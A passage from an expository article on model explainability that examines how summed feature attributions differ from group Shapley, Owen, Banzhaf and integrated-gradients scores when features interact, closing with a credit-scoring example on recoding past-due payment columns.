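# Adding Up Feature Attributions into Concept Attributions, and What Interactions Do to the Sum

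## Feature scores and what a group's score could mean

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of features, such as the entries on a loan application, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a film review, and returns a number, such as a predicted risk of default. The attribution gives each feature a positive or negative score for its part in producing that number. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the example of a hospital patient whose predicted risk of Alzheimer's disease is higher than a standard patient's. The scores divide the difference among the entries in the patient's record.

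A model may take hundreds of columns as input, and even a small photograph has thousands of pixels, so analysts often group features under names that people recognise. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) sort the inputs of a hypothetical house-price model into "house attributes" (type, floor area, number of rooms, building year), "locality" (distance to the nearest shop, public transport or gym) and a few other groups. The obvious score for a group is the sum of its members' scores, especially since the popular methods already produce scores that add up to the model's output. Whether that sum is misleading depends on how the model combines its features and on what the reader takes the sum to mean.

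Here, a concept is a named set of inputs, such as payment history, a phrase, or a region of an image. A concept can also be a direction in the space of a neural network layer's values, or a block of those values. The same arithmetic applies to these internal concepts because attribution can divide credit among items other than raw inputs, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

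### What it means for a feature to be absent

A feature's score compares the model's actual output with some alternative output. For a linear model, Butler and colleagues give the standard rule, which multiplies the feature's coefficient by the difference between its actual value and a reference value. A feature with a coefficient of 3, an actual value of 10 and a reference value of 8 scores 6. The reference values for all the features make up the baseline, the input that stands for "feature absent".

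Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by analogy with blame. When people hold something responsible for an outcome, they picture the outcome without it. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for image models and a vector of zeros for text. It also advises choosing a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output. That advice does not settle what counts as absence. Sarpong and Commey object that black pixels also carry information. With a black baseline, the dark parts of a photograph are treated as already missing.

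For nonlinear models, we need the output for every combination of present and absent features. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. If N is the set of all features, v(N) is the ordinary output f(x), and v(∅) is the output when no features are present. Few models accept missing inputs, so we have to choose what replaces the absent features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts published methods by this choice. Some methods set absent features to zero or blur them, some fill them in with a generative model, and others use separate models trained without them.

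One of the two main approaches fills in every absent feature from a fixed baseline x′, so that v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) and each value requires only one run of the model. The other averages the model's output over many fillings drawn from data. Its marginal version draws the absent features without regard to the present ones, while its conditional version draws them only from cases that match the present ones, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. If a loan applicant has a credit history of twenty years and the analyst treats age as absent, the marginal version will sometimes fill in an age of 22, but the conditional version will not.

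The two versions agree if all features are independent. When features are dependent, marginal averaging often feeds the model combinations that could never occur, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out. Conditional averaging requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, and it can give credit to features that the model ignores. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features. The fitted model used only three of them, but the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well.

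Practitioners tend to use the marginal version. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, reports that it is the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for models built from decision trees. Gnasso prefers the conditional version for identifying which features carry information, but considers the choice unsettled because the two versions measure different things. The analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* gave the highest marks for clarity to another variant, which draws a value for each absent feature separately and so produces even more impossible combinations.

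### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Once v is in place, a rule has to turn its many values into one score per feature. The best-known rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and v(S) is the payoff. Start with every feature absent, switch the features on one at a time in a random order, and note how much v changes when feature i comes on. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. In symbols, with n features and the sum running over every set S that does not contain i:

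φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the features in S precede i in a random order. Shapley proved that this scoring rule is the only one with four properties: the scores add up to the whole payoff, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores. Exact scores require computing v for all 2ⁿ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, so most software samples orders or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

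Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, suits models with usable slopes, such as neural networks. It does not switch features on and off. It moves all of them together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and adds up the model's sensitivity to feature i along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough, even for an image with ten thousand pixels.

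Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. This means that the scores of all features add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, f(x) − f(x′), or in general to v(N) − v(∅). Shapley values satisfy it because, when the changes along any one order are summed, the intermediate values cancel and leave only the end minus the start. Integrated gradients satisfy it by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

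Completeness constrains only the total over all features, not the score of any single feature or smaller group. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first is smaller all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature one half. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, and the researchers call a preference between them somewhat subjective.

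More than two methods can disagree about feature scores. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) describe a family of complete rules, one for every way of weighting the possible orders in which features are switched on. Take the product f = x₁x₂ at input (1, 1) with a zero baseline. A rule that always switches on x₁ first gives all the credit to x₂, the opposite rule gives it all to x₁, and mixtures of the two can give any split in between. They argue that completeness is the one property an attribution really needs, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. That is a fair argument for the full list of scores, but completeness does not fix the subtotal for a smaller group. For example, scores of 5, 3 and 2 and scores of 1, 1 and 8 both add up to 10, but the first two features total 8 in one list and 2 in the other.

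### Interaction terms

Subtotals become ambiguous when features interact. Butler and colleagues use "interact" to mean that the strength of one feature's influence on the output depends on the value of another feature. Interaction in this sense is a property of the model's behaviour and differs from correlation between the inputs.

The interaction term m(T) measures the part of the output that appears only when all the features in T are present. Mathematicians know it as the Möbius coefficient and game theorists as the Harsanyi dividend. Its formula adds and subtracts the values of all subsets S of T, including the empty set and T itself:

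m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S)

For a single feature this gives m({a}) = v({a}) − v(∅), the change from switching on a alone. For two features it gives

m({a, b}) = v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅)

which is the change from switching on both, minus the two separate changes. The product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline has 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1: neither feature does anything alone. The term can also be negative. If either of two warning signs is enough to raise an alarm worth 1, and both together still raise an alarm worth 1, then m = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which marks the two as redundant.

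The terms for all subsets of S, including the empty set, sum exactly to v(S). The full list of 2ⁿ terms therefore determines v completely, but it is too long to read. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) presents the Shapley value as a summary of this list that divides each interaction term equally among its features.

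Butler and colleagues warn that nobody can detect an interaction from the feature scores alone. For example, at input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the product x₁x₂, which is pure interaction, gives each feature a score of one half. The average (x₁ + x₂)/2 has no interaction and gives the same scores.

Interaction terms depend on the value function as much as on the model. Sarpong and Commey also compute the scores of the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) for the baseline (1, 0). The output still rises from 0 to 1, but the scores are now 0 and 1 because only the second feature differs from its baseline. The interaction term is now 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. Both sets of scores are correct, since each describes a different comparison. Fumagalli and colleagues show that under the conditional version of v, even a linear model of two correlated features has a non-zero interaction term. Il Idrissi and colleagues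 add that no rule for dividing credit can fix a badly chosen value function.

### Four readings of a group's credit

Let G be a group of features, such as the columns that make up "payment history". Someone who asks how much G mattered may mean any of four quantities.

The summed score is the total of the individual scores of the features in G. It can be computed without choosing groups in advance, and it is always consistent with the feature scores shown beside it. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) call this sum the "trivial" group explainer and consider it more natural to treat whole groups as players.

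Doing so yields the group Shapley value. The analyst first divides all the features into groups, then applies Shapley's formula to the groups, switching on each group as a block. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the summed score, which in general is not a Shapley value and takes far longer to compute exactly. For 50 features in 5 groups, they put the reduction in computation from grouping at a factor of more than 10¹³. They concede that grouping can hide the contribution of a single feature of interest. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) describes a related measure, the Merge Shapley value, which merges only G and leaves every other feature as a separate player. It can differ from the group Shapley value.

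The other two quantities involve no averaging over orders. The group-alone effect, v(G) − v(∅), is the change in output when only G is present. The group-removal effect, v(N) − v(N∖G), is the drop in output when G is removed from the full input. In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) separate the corresponding questions about how groups affect a model's prediction error: what a group contributes in the presence of the others, what it contributes on its own, and how to divide the total fairly.

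In a purely additive model, these ways of scoring a group all give the same number. Let f = 2a + 3b + 4c, with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero, and let the groups be {a, b} and {c}. The full output is 9. Feature a scores 2 and feature b scores 3 under both Shapley values and integrated gradients, so the summed score of {a, b} is 5. The group Shapley value, which is the average change in output when {a, b} is added first or second, is also 5, because the output goes from 0 to 5 in the first case and from 4 to 9 in the second. The group alone produces 5, and removing it from the full input lowers the output by 5, from 9 to 4.

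A small game from Kępczyński and Skibski shows how the four differ. Two players together produce one unit of a good, two others together produce a second unit, and there is no other cooperation. Written as a model, the game is f = ab + cd, with every input at 1 and every baseline value at 0. The table shows the group {a, c}, which has one member from each pair, with {b, d} as the other group.

| Quantity | {a, b} in 2a + 3b + 4c | {a, c} in ab + cd |
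|---|---|---|
| Summed score (Shapley) | 2 + 3 = 5 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Group Shapley value | (5 + 5)/2 = 5 | (0 + 2)/2 = 1 |
| Group-alone effect | 5 − 0 = 5 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Group-removal effect | 9 − 4 = 5 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The scores differ because they count the interaction terms differently. The group-alone effect counts only terms whose features are all in the group, and {a, c} has none. The group-removal effect counts in full every term that includes any member of the group, which here means both products. The two Shapley quantities count a share of each term that includes features both inside and outside the group. Only these two are complete across groups, meaning that the groups' scores add up to the output. They give {a, c} and {b, d} 1 each, which adds up to the output of 2, while the group-alone effects add up to 0 and the group-removal effects to 4.

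Kępczyński and Skibski also object that {a, b} has a summed score of 1 in this model, the same as {a, c}, although removing {a, b} lowers the output by one unit and removing {a, c} lowers it by two. They propose a fifth measure, the Union Shapley value, which counts only one player's share of each interaction term, even when the term involves several members of the group. It gives {a, b} a score of 1/2 and {a, c} a score of 1. Someone who adds up feature scores for a concept in such a model has computed the first row of the table, and may well be reporting it to people who wanted to know what happens when the concept is removed.

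## Summing Shapley values when three features multiply

In the model ab + cd, the summed score and the group Shapley value of {a, c} were both 1. The two scores can differ only when a model has an interaction among at least three features, and the smallest example is a product of three features.

### The product and its twin

Let f = x₁x₂x₃, with every input at 1 and every baseline value at 0. The output is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose features 1 and 2 form one concept, {1, 2}, and feature 3 forms another, {3}.

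If we switch the features on in a random order, the output stays at 0 until the last one is on, so that feature gets credit for the whole increase of 1. Each feature comes last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Integrated gradients give the same scores for this product. The summed score of {1, 2} is therefore 2/3. If we instead treat the groups {1, 2} and {3} as the players, there are only two orders, and {1, 2} comes last in one of them, so its group Shapley value is 1/2. Switching on only {1, 2} leaves the output at 0, and removing it from the full input lowers the output from 1 to 0.

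The Shapley scores are the same as before if the model instead outputs 1 when at least one of the three features is present, f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃). The first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the later ones add nothing. Each feature comes first in two of the six orders, so it scores 1/3, and {1, 2} comes first in one of the two group orders, so it scores 1/2. But {1, 2} alone now raises the output to 1, and removing it from the full set changes nothing, because feature 3 keeps the output at 1.

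| Quantity for {1, 2} | All three needed | At least one needed |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score (Shapley) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Group Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Group-alone effect | 0 | 1 |
| Group-removal effect | 1 | 0 |

If the output represents a refused loan, deleting the concept overturns the refusal in the first model but changes nothing in the second. The applicant can't tell from 2/3 or 1/2 which of these is the case.

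The scores match because reversing an order puts its last feature first, and reversing every order gives the same set of orders. Every value function has a counterpart in which each group's group-alone and group-removal effects are swapped, and by the same argument the two functions have the same Shapley values.

The Union Shapley value does separate the two models. Kępczyński and Skibski compute it by removing the group's members one at a time and adding up the Shapley value each has just before its removal. In the product, feature 1 has 1/3 and feature 2 has 0 once feature 1 is removed, so the total is 1/3. In the twin, feature 1 has 1/3 and feature 2 then has 1/2, so the total is 5/6. They describe the measure as the damage that a group's departure does to the game, meaning the drop in a "potential" (the sum of m(T)/|T| over all interaction terms) rather than the drop in output. The group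 in the product therefore scores lower even though removing it wipes out the output.

### How each score divides an interaction

The gap between 2/3 and 1/2 comes from the interaction terms. The Shapley value divides each term m(T) equally among the features in T, so summing the scores of a group G gives G a share |T ∩ G| / |T| of m(T), the fraction of T's features that belong to G.

The group Shapley value divides the same terms by counting groups. When groups are the players, the value of a set of groups is the sum of all terms whose features lie within those groups. Terms that touch exactly the groups A and B, however many features they involve, act together as a single interaction between A and B, and Shapley's rule splits it in half. In general, if T touches k(T) groups, each of them gets 1/k(T) of the term. So, with both sums running over the sets T that contain at least one feature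 of G:

summed score of G = Σ m(T) × |T ∩ G| / |T|

group Shapley value of G = Σ m(T) / k(T)

Kępczyński and Skibski give the share for the Merge Shapley value, which merges only G, as 1/(t − q + 1), where T has t features and q of them are in G.

| Where the features of T lie | Share of G in the summed score | Share of G in the group Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| All in G | 1 | 1 |
| One in G, one in another group | 1/2 | 1/2 |
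| One in G, one in each of two other groups | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two in G, one in another group | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| One in G, two in another group | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two in G, two in another group | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three in G, one in another group | 3/4 | 1/2 |

An interaction inside one group doesn't make the two scores differ, however complicated it is, because both count it in full. Neither does an interaction between two features in different groups. The smallest interaction that makes the scores differ has three features, two in one group and one in another. Larger interactions do so too, unless they have the same number of features in every group they involve. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so a group's two scores may be equal even if the model contains unevenly split interactions.

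This rule for arbitrary groupings is derived here from the two formulas, but it agrees with published results on special cases. Kępczyński and Skibski show that merging a group leaves its total unchanged in games where players interact only in pairs. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, found that whether two players gain by merging depends on a "third difference", which measures how another player's presence changes their interaction.

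Even when the two Shapley scores agree, the other two readings can differ from them, as they did for {a, c} in ab + cd. All four always agree if no interaction crosses a group boundary. With a fixed baseline, this holds for any model that is additive across groups.

In the "at least one" model, the three single-feature terms have coefficient +1, the three pair terms have −1 and the three-way term has +1. The two scores divide only the three-way term differently, so the sign of its coefficient decides which score is larger. That coefficient is also +1 in the product, so the gap is 1/6 in both models.

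A negative three-way term reverses the gap, making the summed score smaller than the group Shapley value. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) discusses Segal's example of a firm that is indispensable to its workers. In the simplest version, the output is 1 if the firm (feature 3) and at least one of two workers (features 1 and 2) are present. The terms are m({1, 3}) = m({2, 3}) = 1 and m({1, 2, 3}) = −1, so each worker has a Shapley value of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The workers' summed score is 1/3, but their group Shapley value is 1/2.

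Taken together, the two workers behave exactly like features 1 and 2 in the product. Each pair contributes nothing without feature 3 and completes the output with it. The group Shapley value is therefore the same in both models, while the summed score is 1/3 for the workers and 2/3 for the product. This is a good reason to prefer the group Shapley value if the reader thinks of the concept as a single thing. Kępczyński and Skibski see a drawback in the same property, since merging hides whether the members of a group depend on each other or can replace each other.

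### How far apart the scores can be

The gap grows with the number of features multiplied together. In a product of ten features, a group of nine has a summed score of 0.9 and a group Shapley value of 0.5. Its Union Shapley value is 0.1, its group-alone effect is 0 and its group-removal effect is 1.

Whether 0.9 or 0.5 is the better answer depends on what the score is for. If it is a reward, Kępczyński and Skibski note, each member should receive an equal share and a group should receive the shares of its members, which gives 0.9. Flores and colleagues defend 0.5 with the example of a vote that must be unanimous. Any party can block the bill, whether it has one seat or many, so they count all parties as equally powerful. They also prove that the two scores differ in only one axiom. For the merged score, that axiom requires a group of c players out of n to get 1/(n − c + 1) when everyone is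 needed. Replacing that value with c/n, and keeping the other axioms, yields the sum of Shapley values.

The choice can also change which group ranks highest. One of their examples is a network of nine people, in which a go-between connects two hubs that each have three other contacts. A set of two or more people is worth 1 if its members can all reach one another without going through anyone outside it, and 0 otherwise. Each hub has a Shapley value of 139/360, and the go-between has 130/360. The two hubs are the best pair by summed score, with 0.77 against 0.75 for a hub and the go-between. But a hub and the go-between are the best pair by merged score, with 0.67 against 0.50 for the two hubs.

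Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal in data on the terrorist network behind the Bali bombing, where they estimated the scores by random sampling. The members who ranked first and third individually had scores of 0.358 and 0.032. Merged, the two scored 0.350, which put them fifteenth among pairs. The researchers attribute this to the top-ranked member already having all of the other's direct contacts.

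### What merging does to the other features

In the three-feature product, merging features 1 and 2 lowers their joint score from 2/3 to 1/2 and raises feature 3's score from 1/3 to 1/2. The model, input and baseline stay the same, but the average covers fewer orders. In two of the six original orders, feature 3 is added between features 1 and 2 and contributes nothing. Merging features 1 and 2 excludes those orders. Feature 3 is added last in two of the remaining four, so its score is 1/2.

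Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, argue that every complete method faces this problem. The scores add up to the same total before and after a merger, so if the features outside the group keep their scores, the group's score must equal the sum of its members' old scores. A complete method must therefore either use plain sums or let the score of a feature outside the group depend on how other features are grouped.

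They find both options undesirable. Their example against plain sums is a cloud application that fails only if two components both fail. When both are healthy, either one guarantees that the application works, so they see no reason for the pair to score higher than one component. They also argue against changing the outsiders' scores, because merging other variables has not altered an outsider's influence.

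The arithmetic is correct, but the objection that scores change with the grouping is weaker. A feature's Shapley value always depends on the other players, because it averages over the ways they can be present. Analysts can accept the change as long as they do not mix scores from different groupings. For example, the group Shapley value of {1, 2} is 1/2 and the ordinary Shapley value of feature 3 is 1/3, which do not add up to the output of 1.

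Oesterle and colleagues give up completeness instead. Their method, ICECREAM, scores any set of variables by how far fixing their values makes the observed output certain:

score of G = 1 − log P(output, with G fixed) / log P(output)

A score of 1 means the set guarantees the output. Suppose each of our three features is present with probability 1/2. In the product, fixing features 1 and 2 as present raises the probability of the observed output from 1/8 to 1/2, which gives a score of 2/3. In the "at least one" model, it raises the probability from 7/8 to 1, which gives a score of 1. Feature 3 also scores 1 in that model, so the two groups' scores add to 2.

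ICECREAM thus separates the twins, but it measures much the same thing as the group-alone effect and does not show what happens when the group is removed. It also cannot handle continuous outputs in its current form, and searching through many possible sets takes a lot of computation.

### Paradoxes of merging and splitting

The same effect occurs in bargaining. Suppose three people can share one euro only if all of them agree. By symmetry, each gets a third. If two of them appoint a joint negotiator, there are only two parties, so the pair gets half, less than the two-thirds its members would get separately. These are the same numbers as in the three-feature product. John Harsanyi discussed this in 1977 as the joint-bargaining paradox, in which people can weaken their position by joining forces.

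Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions*, studied a bargaining procedure in which players keep their individual chances to make proposals after they join a coalition. This procedure yields a Shapley value for groups that weights each group by its size. The paradox then disappears for convex games, in which a player adds more when more of the others are already present. In the product, the weights 2 and 1 restore the share of {1, 2} to two-thirds.

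For feature attribution, however, weighting by size would let an analyst raise a concept's score by adding irrelevant columns to it. If the model is x₁x₃ and feature 2 does nothing, the concept {1, 2} still scores 2/3 under this weighting, while its summed score and ordinary group Shapley value are both 1/2.

Merging can raise a group's total as well as lower it. If we merge only G, the summed share of a term exceeds the merged share by (q − 1)(t − q) / (t(t − q + 1)), where t and q are again the numbers of features in T and in T ∩ G. This difference is never negative, and it is zero when T lies inside G or contains only one feature of G. Merging therefore lowers the group's total for positive terms that include two or more members of G and at least one outsider, and raises it for negative ones. This fits a condition that Flores and colleagues report from Derks and Tijs's *On merge properties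 of the Shapley value*: merging is profitable whenever every positive term either lies inside the group or includes at most one of its members.

*Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) gives an example of each kind. The first has four interchangeable players, and sets of one, two, three and four players are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9. Merging two players raises their total from 9/2 to 14/3 because the four-way term is −1. In the second, each of three players is worth 1 alone, each pair is worth 2, and all three together are worth a, where a > 3. The three-way term, a − 3, is positive, so merging two players lowers their total from 2a/3 to (a + 1)/2. With a = 6, it falls from 4 to 3.5.

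Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no other complete rule avoids both effects if it is anonymous, meaning that it ignores the players' names. They call a rule merging-proof if no group gains by merging, and splitting-proof if no player gains by splitting into several. A rule with both properties would always give a merged group the sum of its members' scores.

The proof uses a game where players 1 and 2 are each worth 1 alone and player 3 is worth 2. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 4, either of them with player 3 is worth 3, and all three are worth 6. Suppose merging never changes a total.

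- Merging players 1 and 2 leaves a player worth 4 and a player worth 2, with 6 for both. The same game results from merging two of three identical players who are worth 2 each and 6 together. Identical players get 2 each, so the merged pair must get 4. In the original game, then, all three players get 2, and players 2 and 3 have a total of 4.
- Merging players 2 and 3 leaves a player worth 3 and a player worth 1, with 6 for both. The same game results from merging three of four identical players for whom one, two, three and four are worth 1, 2, 3 and 6. Identical players get 1.5 each, so the merged player must get 4.5.

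Players 2 and 3 would have to get both 4 and 4.5, which is impossible. The games in this proof are all convex, and adding a player never lowers the value, so the contradiction does not depend on unusual value functions. A method can easily satisfy just one of the two properties, but that is not very useful. For example, dividing the output equally among all features, whatever they contribute, is merging-proof.

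### The Owen value

The Owen value gives a consistent set of scores for both groups and single features. Guillermo Owen proposed it in 1977 for games in which the players already belong to groups. It averages over only those orders in which each group's members are added consecutively.

For the product with groups {1, 2} and {3}, four orders keep each group together: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Feature 3 comes last in two of them, and features 1 and 2 come last in one each, so the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. They add up to the output of 1, and the first two add up to 1/2, the group Shapley value of {1, 2}. The "at least one" model has the same Owen values, so this method does not distinguish the two models either.

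The Owen value splits each interaction term m(T) equally among the groups with features in T, then splits each group's part equally among its features in T. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe a wider family of scores with this two-step structure. The structure also reduces computation, because the number of values needed to score one group's features grows as 2^(number of groups + size of that group) instead of 2^(number of features). For 50 features in five groups of ten, the exponent falls from 50 to 15.

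Every feature's Owen value depends on the grouping, which is the consequence Oesterle and colleagues object to. If we move feature 2 into a group with feature 3, the Owen values become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Feature 1's score doubles although the model hasn't changed. A table of Owen values is therefore hard to interpret without the list of groups. The interaction indices avoid choosing groups by reporting interactions separately instead of dividing them all among single features.

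### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value keeps sums intact in one special case. Like the Shapley value, it averages the change in output when feature i joins the features already present, but it gives every set S of other features the same weight:

Bᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

In the product, feature 1 changes the output only when features 2 and 3 are both present. This is one of the four possible sets of other features, so each feature's Banzhaf value is 1/4. If we merge features 1 and 2 into one player, that player changes the output in one of two cases, so its value is 1/2, the sum of the two original values. This holds for any two players in any game, and Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, characterised the value by how it behaves when two players merge.

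Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) point out in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that the property fails for larger groups. If we merge all three features of the product, the single remaining player scores 1, while the three separate scores add up to 3/4. This is because a feature's Banzhaf value includes a share 1/2^(t−1) of each t-feature interaction it belongs to. Adding up the scores of q members of an interaction gives a share of q/2^(t−1), while merging them gives 1/2^(t−q). The two are equal only if 2^(q−1) = q, which holds only for q = 1 and q = 2.

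Even for pairs, the guarantee covers only one merger at a time. In a product of four features, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/8, so the values of features 1 and 2 sum to 1/4, which is also the score they get when merged. If we then merge features 3 and 4, the score of the first pair rises to 1/2. An analyst who sorts all the columns of a dataset into pairs therefore cannot assume that the summed values match the scores of the merged pairs.

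The Banzhaf value is also not complete. In a product of ten features, each scores 1/512, and together they account for about 2% of the output. Merging features still changes the scores of those outside the group. In the three-feature product, merging features 1 and 2 raises the score of feature 3 from 1/4 to 1/2. Rescaling the scores to add up to the output restores completeness, but then each feature scores 1/3 before merging and the merged pair scores 1/2, as with Shapley values.

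## Past-due payments in a credit model

A credit record usually has several columns for late payments, one for each degree of lateness. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, treat these columns as one group and compare three scores for it: summed integrated gradients, summed Shapley values and the group Shapley value. Lenders in the United States must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a lender has cause to report several related columns as one reason. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau withdrew its guidance on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty itself comes from Regulation B and, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), still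 applied in July 2026.

### Merging features under integrated gradients

The Banzhaf value preserves the total of the merged features' scores only when two features merge. Integrated gradients preserve that total for groups of any size and also leave the scores of all other features unchanged.

To see why, replace the features of a group G with one variable t that moves all of them together, from their baseline values at t = 0 to their actual values at t = 1. The model becomes

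g(t, x_rest) = f(x′_G + t(x_G − x′_G), x_rest)

By the chain rule, the slope of g in t is the sum of the members' slopes, each multiplied by the distance that the member travels. With the sum running over the features in G:

∂g/∂t = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients move t from 0 to 1 at the same pace as the other features, so the path passes through the same points as before the merger. Integrating the left-hand side along this path gives the score of t, and integrating the right-hand side gives the sum of the members' separate scores, so the two are equal.

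In the three-feature product from the previous section, merging features 1 and 2 turns the model into t²x₃. The slope in t is 2tx₃, which equals 2α² along the path, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 2/3. This equals the sum of the two features' separate scores of 1/3 each. Feature 3 also keeps its score of 1/3, whereas the group Shapley value changes it.

This works only if the merged variable takes the same values it would have along the original straight path. If an analyst stores the product z = x₁x₂ as a single column, the model becomes zx₃, and integrated gradients give z only 1/2. Halfway along the new path, z is 1/2, but halfway along the original path, where features 1 and 2 moved as separate variables, their product was 1/4.

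### Charging by the unit

Economists know integrated gradients as a way to divide a joint cost among agents who each order a quantity of some good. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) identifies integrated gradients with Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, and fixed-baseline Shapley values with Shapley-Shubik cost sharing.

Sprumont (2005), in *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method*, considers goods that come in whole units. The method treats every unit of every good as a separate player, prices each unit at its Shapley value, and charges an agent the total for her units. If two agents merge their orders, the units and their prices stay the same, so the joint bill does too. Sprumont calls this property "no merging or splitting". Among methods that satisfy Additivity and Dummy, only Aumann-Shapley has it. Additivity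 and Dummy are the cost-sharing names for two of Shapley's four properties. Additivity concerns sums of games, and Dummy concerns players who never change the payoff.

All methods that satisfy Additivity and Dummy belong to a family that Moulin and Vohra describe in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (2003). Each is an average over routes from zero to the full order. On each route, the agent whose quantity rises pays for the resulting increase in cost. Under Shapley-Shubik, an agent's whole order arrives at once. Under Aumann-Shapley, it arrives one unit at a time, mixed with the units of the other agents.

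The model x₁²x₂ at input (1, 1) with a zero baseline shows how step size affects attributions. If each feature moves in one step, the output stays at zero until both have moved, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If each feature moves in two half-steps, there are six possible orders, and feature 1's average share rises to 7/12. With K steps per feature, its share is (4K − 1)/(6K), which is 0.65 for ten steps and approaches 2/3 as the steps get smaller. Integrated gradients give this limit directly. At the point (α, α) on the straight path, the slopes for features 1 and 2 are 2α² and α², which integrate to scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

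Sprumont's result is consistent with Knudsen and Østerdal's proof that no complete, anonymous rule is both merging-proof and splitting-proof, because their proof covers rules that use only the values v(S), where every feature is fully on or fully off. At input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂ have the same v, so any such rule must give both functions the same scores. Integrated gradients also use the outputs in between, which still reflect a merger. In t²x₃, for example, the exponent is 2 because t stands for two features.

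The method therefore depends on the scale on which the analyst records a feature. If the table contains the square of feature 1 instead of feature 1, x₁²x₂ becomes a product of two columns, and the score drops from 2/3 to 1/2. The Shapley value is 1/2 either way, because recoding a single feature does not change v.

### Recoding the same payments

Credit data can be coded in many such ways, and Chen and colleagues argue that a group's score should not depend on which one is chosen. Their examples use the logistic function σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Since σ(−10) is about 0.00005 and σ(10) is about 0.99995, nearly all the outputs below are close to 0 or 1.

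Let x₁ be the number of payments less than three months late, x₂ the number more than three months late, and x₃ the applicant's yearly income. The model is f = σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃). The coefficients are invented, and income happens to raise the output. Another lender might replace x₁ with the total number of late payments, x₁ + x₂. That lender has the same information and can make the same predictions with σ(−10 + total + x₂ + x₃).

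With a zero baseline and the input (0, 40, 20), feature 1 is at its baseline, so it has a Shapley value of 0. Either of the other two features is enough to raise the output from almost 0 to almost 1, so each has a Shapley value of about 1/2, and the past-due group totals 1/2. In the other lender's coding, the same applicant is (40, 40, 20), and any one of the three features is enough. This is the "at least one" model from the previous section, so the group totals 2/3.

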